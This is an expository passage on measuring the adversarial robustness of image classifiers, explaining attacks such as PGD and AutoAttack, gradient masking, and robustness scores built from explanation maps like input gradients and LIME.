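# Measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers with explanation maps

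## Adversarial robustness, attacks and explanation maps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of parameters that are adjusted by training on labelled pictures. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep returning the right label when someone slightly alters the pixels to cause a mistake. Ordinary training produces almost no adversarial robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, cite a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whose accuracy falls from 84% to 0% under attack, although the altered pictures look identical to the originals.

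Researchers normally measure robustness by attacking the classifier and counting its mistakes. Some have proposed estimating it from explanation maps instead. An explanation map is an array that gives each pixel or region a value for its influence on the classifier's output, and people usually view it as a heat map laid over the image. The proposed methods reduce a model's maps to a single number meant to indicate robustness. Whether it does depends on what attacks measure, how reliably they measure it, and what the values in a map represent.

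### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

Write an image as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. For each of $K$ classes the network computes a logit $z_i(x)$, a raw score that can take any value, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

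The softmax preserves the order of the classes, so logits and probabilities give the same prediction. The margin is the predicted class's logit minus another class's logit. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label.

An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$, with size at most a budget $\varepsilon$, that makes the classifier err on $x+\delta$. Papers usually measure size with either the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, or the L2 norm, which is the ordinary length of the vector, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 4 on that scale.

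The L2 and L-infinity norms allow quite different changes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift one value by half its range if the others stay fixed, which exceeds an L-infinity budget of 8/255. With that L-infinity budget, an attacker can shift all 3,072 values by 8/255 at once, a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other rules out, and a robustness figure means very little unless its norm and budget are reported with it.

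### Robust accuracy and the robustness radius

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. Ideally, an image would count only if no perturbation within that budget caused an error. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing this ideal exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for any network of useful size.

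The robustness radius drops the fixed budget and describes a single image. It is the smallest perturbation, in a stated norm, that changes the classifier's decision. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, write it as

$$\rho(x) = \inf_{e}\,\{\|e\| : F(x+e) \neq F(x)\},$$

where $F(x)$ is the predicted class. The correct label appears nowhere in this formula, so one can estimate the radius on unlabelled images. An image that the model already gets wrong can even have a large radius.

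Apart from ties at the boundary, robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose radius exceeds $\varepsilon$. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the budget. Suppose both models classify every clean image correctly, and model A has a radius of 3/255 on every image, while model B has a radius of 1/255 on half of them and 10/255 on the rest. Model A then has a robust accuracy of 100% at a budget of 2/255 and 0% at 4/255, while model B has 50% at both. Anyone who summarizes robustness in one number has to say which of these rankings it should reproduce.

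For a linear classifier with two classes, which decides by the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle + b$, the L2 radius has an exact formula: $|\langle w,x\rangle + b| / \|w\|_2$. The numerator says how far the score is from flipping, and the denominator is the length of the score's gradient, meaning how fast the score can change per unit of movement. Etmann and colleagues carry the idea over to a network with many classes, with $c$ for the predicted one:

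$$\tilde{\rho}(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_c(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|_2}$$

This "linearized robustness" equals the true radius only if the logits are linear functions of the image all the way to the decision boundary, which is typically not true of real networks. It is still the simplest reason to expect gradients to carry information about robustness. However, a small gradient helps only if the margin in the numerator has not shrunk too.

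### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to look for an adversarial perturbation is to climb the loss. Gradients make this cheap, because one backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. For an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

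1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$, up or down, whichever way the gradient indicates that the loss will rise.
4. Where a value has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, set it back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
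5. Return to step 2 until the allotted number of steps is used up, then check the predicted class.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $L$ for the loss, one pass is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right).$$

For an L2 budget the attacker steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; the procedure descends on the negative loss.)

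Such a climb may not end at the highest loss within the budget. To test how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find.

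The same paper turned the attack into a training method. In adversarial training, the training procedure attacks the model as it learns and updates the parameters on the perturbed images. Formally it looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

with PGD standing in for the inner maximum. The price is computation: in the setting that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured, one training iteration took 3.92 times as long as an ordinary one. The method has nevertheless held up where many rivals have not, and it supplies most of the "robust" models against which researchers check explanation-based scores.

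### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD has settings, and poor settings make a model look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks one after another, each on the images that survived the ones before:

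- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a different loss, the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that multiplying all logits by a constant has no effect (the ensemble uses a variant that aims at chosen wrong classes);
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class instead of the worst one within a budget;
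- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack on the list, which would have made it the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study if no other attack had been run, but its accuracy under the second was 0%.

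RobustBench is a public leaderboard, with a downloadable collection of models, that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack. They chose AutoAttack because it needs no tuning for each new model, combines attacks that use the model's internals with one that does not, and improved on almost all the original evaluations. The main budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure. *RobustBench* excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimization loop while classifying, because standard attacks tend to fail on them for reasons that have little to do with robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field, and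 RobustBench's published figures are a convenient comparison for anyone proposing a new score.

### Upper bounds, certificates and gradient masking

A successful attack proves that a model is fragile on an image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, since a better attack might have succeeded. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the smallest perturbation that an attack finds is an upper bound on the robustness radius. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the decision on a given image. The share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The two bounds can be close. Croce and Hein report a model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and an attacked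 accuracy of 93.96%. Its designers trained it with certification in mind. For most other models, the certified figure is far below the attacked one, so RobustBench leaves certificates out.

The looseness of the upper bound depends on the attack, and gradient masking can make the bound very loose. Gradient masking is any condition in which gradients near an image mislead attacks, so that a weak model looks robust. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example that needs only one line of code, which rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels before the image enters a fragile network. The rounding barely changes the picture, and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The paper criticizes CLEVER, a score that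 estimates robustness from gradients at sampled points and fails on this model for the same reason.

Researchers have mostly encountered masking by accident or as a side effect of a defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. Some contained steps with no usable derivative, others randomized their input, and others ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. An attacker can easily get around a rounding step by running the network as usual but computing the gradient as if the rounding had done nothing. With this and similar methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the last one partly.

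They also list symptoms that should raise suspicion: a random search or an attack without gradients beats PGD, one big step beats many small ones, or accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. Such checks are still used. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from outputs alone, and reports masking in one of the model types it tests. However, passing such checks does not prove that a defence works, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that completely ineffective defences can probably satisfy every item on its own checklist.

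### How explanation maps are computed

The plain input gradient is the oldest and simplest of the four maps that matter here. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes the derivative of a class logit $z_c$ with respect to every pixel value, $\partial z_c / \partial x_i$, in one backward pass. A large magnitude means that a small change to that pixel would change the logit a lot. However, the map describes the model's behaviour only at a single input, and in ordinary networks it tends to look like noise.

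Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up gradients along a straight path. The path begins at a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and ends at the real image. The value for pixel $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt,$$

where $F$ is the model's output for the class; in practice a sum over a few dozen points on the path replaces the integral. The values add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so each can pass for a pixel's share in the change of output. The baseline leaves its mark: a pixel that is black in the image gets exactly zero when the baseline is black, however much the model depends on it.

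*Grad-CAM* (2016) explains a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, using the output of its last convolutional layer. This output is a stack of coarse grids of activations, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the class logit with respect to every cell of every grid, averages the derivatives within each grid to get that grid's weight, and adds up the weighted grids. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the map to the size of the image. The result is a smooth blob that marks a region in far less detail than a pixel gradient. Because the map combines derivatives with activations, its values do not directly measure how fast the output changes with the pixels.

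*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which uses no gradients, so anyone who can query the model can compute its explanations. For images, LIME divides the picture into segments of similar colour, blanks out random subsets of them, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which segments are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The regression coefficients are the explanation. However, blanking out a whole segment is a much larger change than 4/255 per value, so a LIME coefficient describes the model's behaviour over a much wider neighbourhood than the one that contains adversarial perturbations.

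### Logit gradients and loss gradients

Papers on this subject often say "the input gradient" without saying of what. The explanation literature usually means the gradient of a logit. Attacks and adversarial training use the gradient of the loss. For the cross-entropy the two have an exact relation, which Croce and Hein write out:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

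The loss gradient is thus a weighted sum of all the logit gradients, with weights that depend on the model's probabilities. If the model gives the correct class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, all the weights are close to 0, and the loss gradient nearly vanishes even where the logit gradients are large.

Multiplying every logit by 10 changes neither the predictions, the robustness radius of any image, nor the true robust accuracy, but it makes every logit gradient ten times as large. For a correctly classified image in a two-class problem with a margin of 2, the probability of the wrong class falls from about 0.12 to about two in a billion, and the loss gradient shrinks by a factor of more than five million. Someone measuring logit gradients would conclude that the model has become more fragile, while someone measuring loss gradients would conclude that it has become far more robust. Croce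 and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose loss gradient was exactly zero for almost every pixel value in floating-point arithmetic, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work again.

Conversely, adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit changes neither the softmax nor the loss gradient, because the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients with weights that sum to zero. But each logit gradient gains an extra $\nabla h$, which can be anything. This second change does not affect the gradient of a margin, the difference between two logits, but the first change does.

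The loss gradient requires the correct label $y$, or a guess at it, while the logit gradient of the predicted class does not.

### Three questions about robustness and explanation

The robustness of a prediction, the robustness of its explanation and the faithfulness of that explanation are separate properties, and the word "robust" in a title does not always show which one the paper studies.

A classifier's prediction is robust if small perturbations of the input don't change the label, and its explanation is robust if they hardly change the map. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe attacks on the map alone, in which perturbations preserve the label but make the map resemble that of a different, chosen image. They also devised a training method that lowered explanation robustness without changing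 classification robustness. This is evidence against a close link between the two, which earlier work had reported rise together.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Experimenters often test this by deleting the pixels with the highest values in the map and measuring how far the class score falls. Faithfulness is independent of the other two properties. A method that returned the same map for every picture would be perfectly robust but would explain nothing. The input gradient of a fragile network is speckled and hard for people to interpret, but it is an accurate derivative.

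The scores in this literature mostly use the explanation to learn about the prediction. A score can track robust accuracy even if the explanation map is not faithful. But if the map does not reflect the model's computation, there is little reason to expect the relation to hold for other models.

### Why score a model without attacking it

Vora and Samala (2022), in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual reasons for measuring robustness without attacks. Most attacks require the model's weights, which a company that offers its model only through an online interface will not share. Computing robust accuracy also requires correct labels, and finding an adversarial perturbation for each image takes several steps of gradient ascent.

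Explanation maps do not automatically avoid these inconveniences. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM need access to the network's internals, just as PGD does. LIME is the only one of the four maps that needs just the model's outputs, and Square Attack needs no more than that. The robustness radius does not need labels. Vora and Samala query the model 1,000 times per image to fit LIME, which takes more passes through the network than a 100-step PGD run. A single input gradient, however, requires little computation.

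The proposals fall into four kinds according to what they measure in the map. Size scores measure the overall magnitude of the gradients or LIME weights, on the reasoning that an output that responds weakly to the pixels is hard to push across a decision boundary. Alignment scores measure how closely the input gradient matches the image, following the observation that people can recognize the object in the gradients of adversarially trained models. Spread scores measure how evenly the map distributes importance over the pixels. Change scores compare the map of a clean image with that of a perturbed one, so they usually still need an attack.

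## Scores based on the size of the explanation

Size scores add up the magnitudes in an explanation map and treat a large total as a sign of fragility. The reasoning behind them is exact only for infinitely small perturbations, and it applies most directly to the loss gradient.

### The first-order bound

Let $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$ be the loss gradient at an image. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta,y) - L(x,y) \approx \langle g,\delta\rangle = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

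With an L-infinity budget, the attacker can choose every $\delta_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ without regard to the others. The best choice is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$, so that each pixel value adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss and nothing cancels. With an L2 budget, the attacker does best by pointing $\delta$ along $g$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The largest first-order increases are therefore

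$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle g,\delta\rangle = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\langle g,\delta\rangle = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general rule: the increase is $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's dual norm. The L1 norm is dual to L-infinity, and the L2 norm is its own dual. Strictly, this bounds only the linear part of the change. Higher-order terms can dominate when the perturbation is not tiny, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge, although in their experiments the first-order term did most of the damage.

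Random noise does much less harm. If the signs of $\delta_i$ are random, the contributions partly cancel, and the loss typically changes by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 derivatives all have the same magnitude, the L1 norm is about 55 times the L2 norm, so the attack changes the loss about 55 times as much as random noise of the same size. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is about 388.

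A score should therefore use the norm that matches the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in freshly initialized networks of most common designs, the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values. In their simplest example, a single output neuron connected to every pixel, the L2 norm stays constant because each derivative shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Someone who used the L2 norm to predict L-infinity robustness in that example would miss that larger images are easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found a large gap between gradient norms on training and test images, which is a good reason to compute such scores only on images not used in training.

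The size of the gradient does not measure how far an image is from the decision boundary. An attack can raise the loss without changing the prediction. In a two-class problem, the model stays correct while the loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose the attack budget is 8/255 and two images are correctly classified. The first has a loss of 0.01 and a gradient with an L1 norm of 20. The attack raises its loss to about 0.64, so the prediction stays correct. The second has a gradient half as large but starts at a loss of 0.5. The attack raises its loss to about 0.81, so the prediction becomes wrong.

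### Linearized robustness

The linearized robustness of Etmann and colleagues divides the margin for each rival class by the L2 norm of the logit-gradient difference and keeps the smallest ratio. The derivation assumes that the logits are affine (linear plus a constant) around the image. A perturbation $e$ then makes class $j$ overtake the predicted class $c$ when $\langle \nabla z_j - \nabla z_c,\, e\rangle$ exceeds the margin $z_c - z_j$. The shortest such $e$ points along the gradient difference, and its length is the margin divided by the norm of that difference. The score uses the smallest ratio because the attacker needs only one rival class to overtake $c$. For an L-infinity budget, the same argument puts the L1 norm in the denominator.

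This ratio equals the true robustness radius if all logits are affine within a ball of at least that radius around the image. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Around almost any image, such a network is exactly affine until some unit switches on or off. In real networks, the affine region is typically too small to meet the condition, but Etmann and colleagues still found a high correlation between the ratio and the smallest perturbation found by a strong L2 attack, on 1,000 validation images each from MNIST and ImageNet. They had trained these networks with a penalty on the gradient, which they conjecture makes ImageNet networks more linear, so the agreement may be weaker for networks with ordinary training.

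Suppose an image has logits 4, 2.5 and 1, and the differences between the top logit's gradient and those of the second and third logits have norms 3 and 10, respectively. The second logit is 1.5 below the top one, which gives a ratio of $1.5/3 = 0.5$. The third is 3 below, but its ratio is only $3/10 = 0.3$. The nearest boundary is therefore the one with the third class, and a score that checked only the top two classes would overstate the radius by two thirds.

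In this example the loss gradient also points in the wrong direction. It weights each rival class's gradient difference by that class's softmax probability, which is about 0.175 for the runner-up and 0.039 for the third class. The weighted vectors have lengths of 0.53 and 0.39. If they are at right angles and the logits are affine, a straight step along the loss gradient first crosses a boundary at a distance of about 0.50, although there is a boundary at 0.3.

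Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves the linearized robustness unchanged, because the margin and the gradients grow by the same factor. Computing this score requires one gradient per class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that is ten times as many gradients as a 100-step PGD attack needs. Linearized robustness is the most principled of the size scores, but it is slower to compute than the attack it might replace.

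### The brittle-score

Vora and Samala expect a robust model to have a small gradient and, because they want to score models without access to the internals, substitute LIME's weights for it. For a model $M$ and $n$ images, each with $d$ input dimensions, they define

$$\text{brittle-score}(M) = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\mathrm{LIME}(M(x_i))\big\|_1.$$

With the usual image version of LIME, the procedure is as follows:

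1. Collect $n$ images of the kind that the model classifies. They need no labels.
2. Run LIME on an image with 1,000 partly blanked copies. This yields one coefficient for each superpixel, the usual name for LIME's segments of similar colour.
3. Add up the absolute values of the coefficients and divide by $d$.
4. Average over the images. A lower score should mean a more robust model.

Vora and Samala used 1,000 images for MNIST, 3,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, so scoring one CIFAR-10 model took three million queries. In a controlled test, they trained three small MNIST networks of different designs, each once normally and once adversarially. The adversarially trained version had the lower score every time. They also say that the score has no meaning on its own and warn against comparing it across datasets.

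Like the gradient norm alone, the formula does not account for the margin. It also does not specify whether the output is a logit or a probability, and the two can lead to very different weights.

### What LIME weights measure

Vora and Samala assume that LIME's weights approximate the gradient. LIME's own sampling gives reason to doubt this. *GLIME* (2023) writes the regression for an image with $m$ superpixels as

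$$w = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[\pi(z')\big(f(z)-v^\top z'\big)^2\right] + \lambda\|v\|_2^2.$$

Each entry of $z'$ is 1 if its superpixel is present and 0 if not, and both values are equally likely. The resulting picture is $z$, the model's output for it is $f(z)$, and $\pi$ gives more weight to pictures that resemble the original. The last term pulls the coefficients towards zero.

On average, then, each copy is missing half its superpixels. The weighting hardly corrects for this. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives the default formula for $\pi$, which still gives a copy with half its superpixels missing about half the weight of the original image. The paper's larger test images had around 60 superpixels, and with that many, practically every one of the 1,000 copies is missing at least a quarter of them. LIME therefore almost never queries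 the model near the original image.

The two quantities differ even for a perfectly linear model, where distance should not matter. By default LIME replaces a missing superpixel with its mean colour. For $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that superpixel $J$ receives, in the limit of many samples, the coefficient

$$\beta_J = \sum_{u\in J}\lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u),$$

where $\bar{x}_u$ is the replacement colour. The gradient $\lambda$ is in the formula, but multiplied by each pixel's difference from the replacement and then added up with its sign. A patch of uniform colour gets a coefficient of zero no matter how sensitive the model is to it. Opposite signs can also cancel. Take a patch of four pixels with values 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 and derivatives 5, −5, 5 and −5. The coefficient is exactly zero. The L1 norm of the gradient is 20, and an attacker with a budget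 of 8/255 can shift the output by 0.63. Adversarial perturbations can exploit just such rapidly alternating gradients, and LIME averages them away.

For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME comes closer to Integrated Gradients, taken along the path from the image to its mean-colour version and summed over each superpixel. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels by dividing the number in both lists by the number in either. On CIFAR-10 this overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On larger photographs it was 0.35 for InceptionV3, a much deeper network, compared with 0.05 for random choice. But even where the rankings agreed, the values of the coefficients were "quite different", and the brittle-score uses only the values. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) treats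 the scale of the coefficients as not particularly relevant, and only their ratios as meaningful.

The segmentation also affects the total. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is fully lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1, but if it spans four, each gets roughly 1/8, so the absolute values add up to about 1/2 for the same detector. All models scored on the same images share the same superpixels, which removes part of the problem. However, a model that relies on one compact patch can still get a higher score than a model that relies on several, for reasons unrelated to small perturbations.

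Brittle-score and robust accuracy could still be correlated, but not for the reason Vora and Samala give. Confidence might explain a correlation instead, because a model's probabilities can fall less when parts of the image are removed if they were lower to begin with.

### Training for small gradients

If robust models merely happen to have small gradients, a size score could fail on robust models built another way. Researchers can test for a causal link by training a network to have small gradients and then attacking it. Double backpropagation, a method from the early 1990s, trains such a network by adding the size of the loss gradient to the training objective. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, by Ross and Doshi-Velez, reported that it protected networks against adversarial images made for other models, an easier test than a direct attack.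 For small perturbation budgets $\varepsilon$, the penalty is closely related to adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, to first order, training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images amounts to penalizing the dual norm of the loss gradient with weight $\varepsilon/2$. On large datasets, though, earlier attempts with gradient penalties had fallen well short of adversarial training.

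Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried again on ImageNet with Swin-B, the base size of the Swin Transformer, a current type of image network. They trained it on natural images alone to minimize

$$0.8\,L(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1,$$

with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and $\sigma = 0.225$, which converts the budget to the scale on which the network receives its pixels. Apart from the weights, the second term is the first-order bound, so the network learns to keep the predicted damage of an attack small without ever seeing an attacked image. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for clean images and under AutoAttack at three budgets.

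| Training of Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the training time. The gap between the two methods grows with perturbation size, as expected if the penalty controls the linear part of the damage and larger perturbations add nonlinear damage. The adversarial training was tuned to 4/255, so training it for 1/255 might have widened the gap at that size. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a small convolutional network, robust accuracy was 39.60% for the penalty and 42.05% for adversarial training.

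Because the penalty acts directly on the gradient, it could cause gradient masking. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and doubling the steps of its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The penalized model's accuracy was about 54% on perturbations made for it directly and 63.59% on perturbations made for the adversarially trained model. If its gradient were masked, one would expect the perturbations made for the other model to work better.

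### Smooth activations

The method failed on an ordinary ResNet-50, a convolutional network with ReLU activations. Penalized as strongly as the networks with smooth activations, it could not fit the objective. Its clean accuracy fell to 16.94%, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 6.82%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then replaced every ReLU with GeLU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no sharp corner at zero. Robust accuracy rose to 30.00% with GeLU and 30.58% with SiLU. Under adversarial training, the choice of activation made little difference, with robust accuracy of 31.60% for ReLU, 32.64% for GeLU and 33.40% for SiLU.

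To reduce a gradient penalty by gradient descent, training has to differentiate the gradient itself. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1 and jumps between them at the corner, so its second derivative contains no information about when a unit is about to switch. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the performance of smooth networks crashed in a similar way without an adaptive optimizer or when the initial learning rate was too high, which may account for some of the earlier disappointing results. The ReLU failure is thus evidence about how to train a network and does not show that small gradients and robustness are unrelated in ReLU networks, since the same ResNet-50 became fairly robust when the training images were perturbed.

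### Gradient size as a cause of robustness

On networks with smooth activations, the intervention gives good evidence that reducing the loss gradient at natural images makes a model robust. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation across already trained models. Under AutoAttack, ordinary Swin-B classified no images correctly, while the penalized network classified more than half correctly without having trained on any perturbed images.

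The penalty reduced both the gradient at each image and the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as one moves away from the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the average L2 norm of the gradient fell from 28.7 in the ordinary network to 0.31 in the penalized one, while the average curvature fell from around a million to 0.79. Because the training flattened the loss around each image as well as at the image itself, it's hard to say how much each change contributed to the robustness. The distinction matters for scores computed only at the image, because a ReLU network can be exactly flat there and steep a short distance away.

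The adversarially trained Swin-B also had an average gradient norm of 0.31, and its curvature of 0.75 was practically the same as the penalized network's. A size score based on these averages would rate the two models as equally robust, yet they differ by 4.54 percentage points under AutoAttack. Between the clean image and the attacked one, the gradient norm rises in both models, but it rises considerably faster in the penalized model, whose loss ends up higher. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network may have overfitted to clean images. To detect the difference, a size score would need gradients from further along the path of an attack, which requires running one.

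Work on other training methods is consistent with this. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) trains networks with 784 input values against perturbations in a few sensitive directions, which it obtains without a search. Only seven such directions accounted for roughly two thirds of the adversarial effect. The paper recommends the method for perturbations of small L2 norm but notes that multi-step adversarial training is substantially better for large ones.

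*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends and found that adversarial training worked best when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, so a smoother activation is not always better. GeLU and SiLU, with maxima of about 0.8 and 0.5, are well below that range, yet they were smooth enough for the gradient penalty to work. The best activation for adversarial training may therefore not be the best one for a gradient penalty, and neither paper compares the two methods across a range of curvatures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) points out that vision transformers use smooth activations by default, so they at least avoid the worst case.

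## Scores based on the match between explanation and image

Alignment scores compare a model's input gradient with the image. The idea goes back to Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), who plotted loss gradients for ordinary and adversarially trained networks in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with classes merged into a few broad groups, such as dogs and insects. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would pick out. For colour images, they only clipped extreme gradient values and rescaled the rest, so the difference did not come from smoothing or averaging. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes that people also ignore, bringing its features closer to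 human perception. They called the experiments exploratory and judged the resemblance by eye.

### The alignment score

Etmann and colleagues turned the resemblance into a number. With $c$ for the predicted class, the alignment of a model at an image $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla z_c(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla z_c(x)\|_2}.$$

This formula uses the gradient of a logit, whereas Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss. To compute the score, one runs the image through the network, takes the gradient of the largest logit with respect to the pixels, and multiplies each pixel value by its derivative. The score is the absolute value of the sum of these products, divided by the gradient's length. This requires one backward pass per image and no label or attack.

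Alignment also equals $\|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. It is 0 if they are at right angles and reaches its maximum, the length of the image, if one is a multiple of the other. The length of the gradient cancels out, so multiplying all logits by 10 has no effect. Unlike a plain cosine, alignment includes the length of the image, so it has the same unit as the L2 norm of a perturbation and can be compared directly with a robustness radius. *DeepDefense* (2025) uses the cosine between the image and the loss gradient as a training target, and claims robustness only to perturbations at right angles to the image.

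### Linear classifiers

Take a two-class linear classifier without a bias, which decides by the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. Its gradient is $w$ at every image. With the bias set to zero, the exact formula for the L2 radius of a linear classifier becomes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle w, x\rangle|}{\|w\|_2} = \alpha(x).$$

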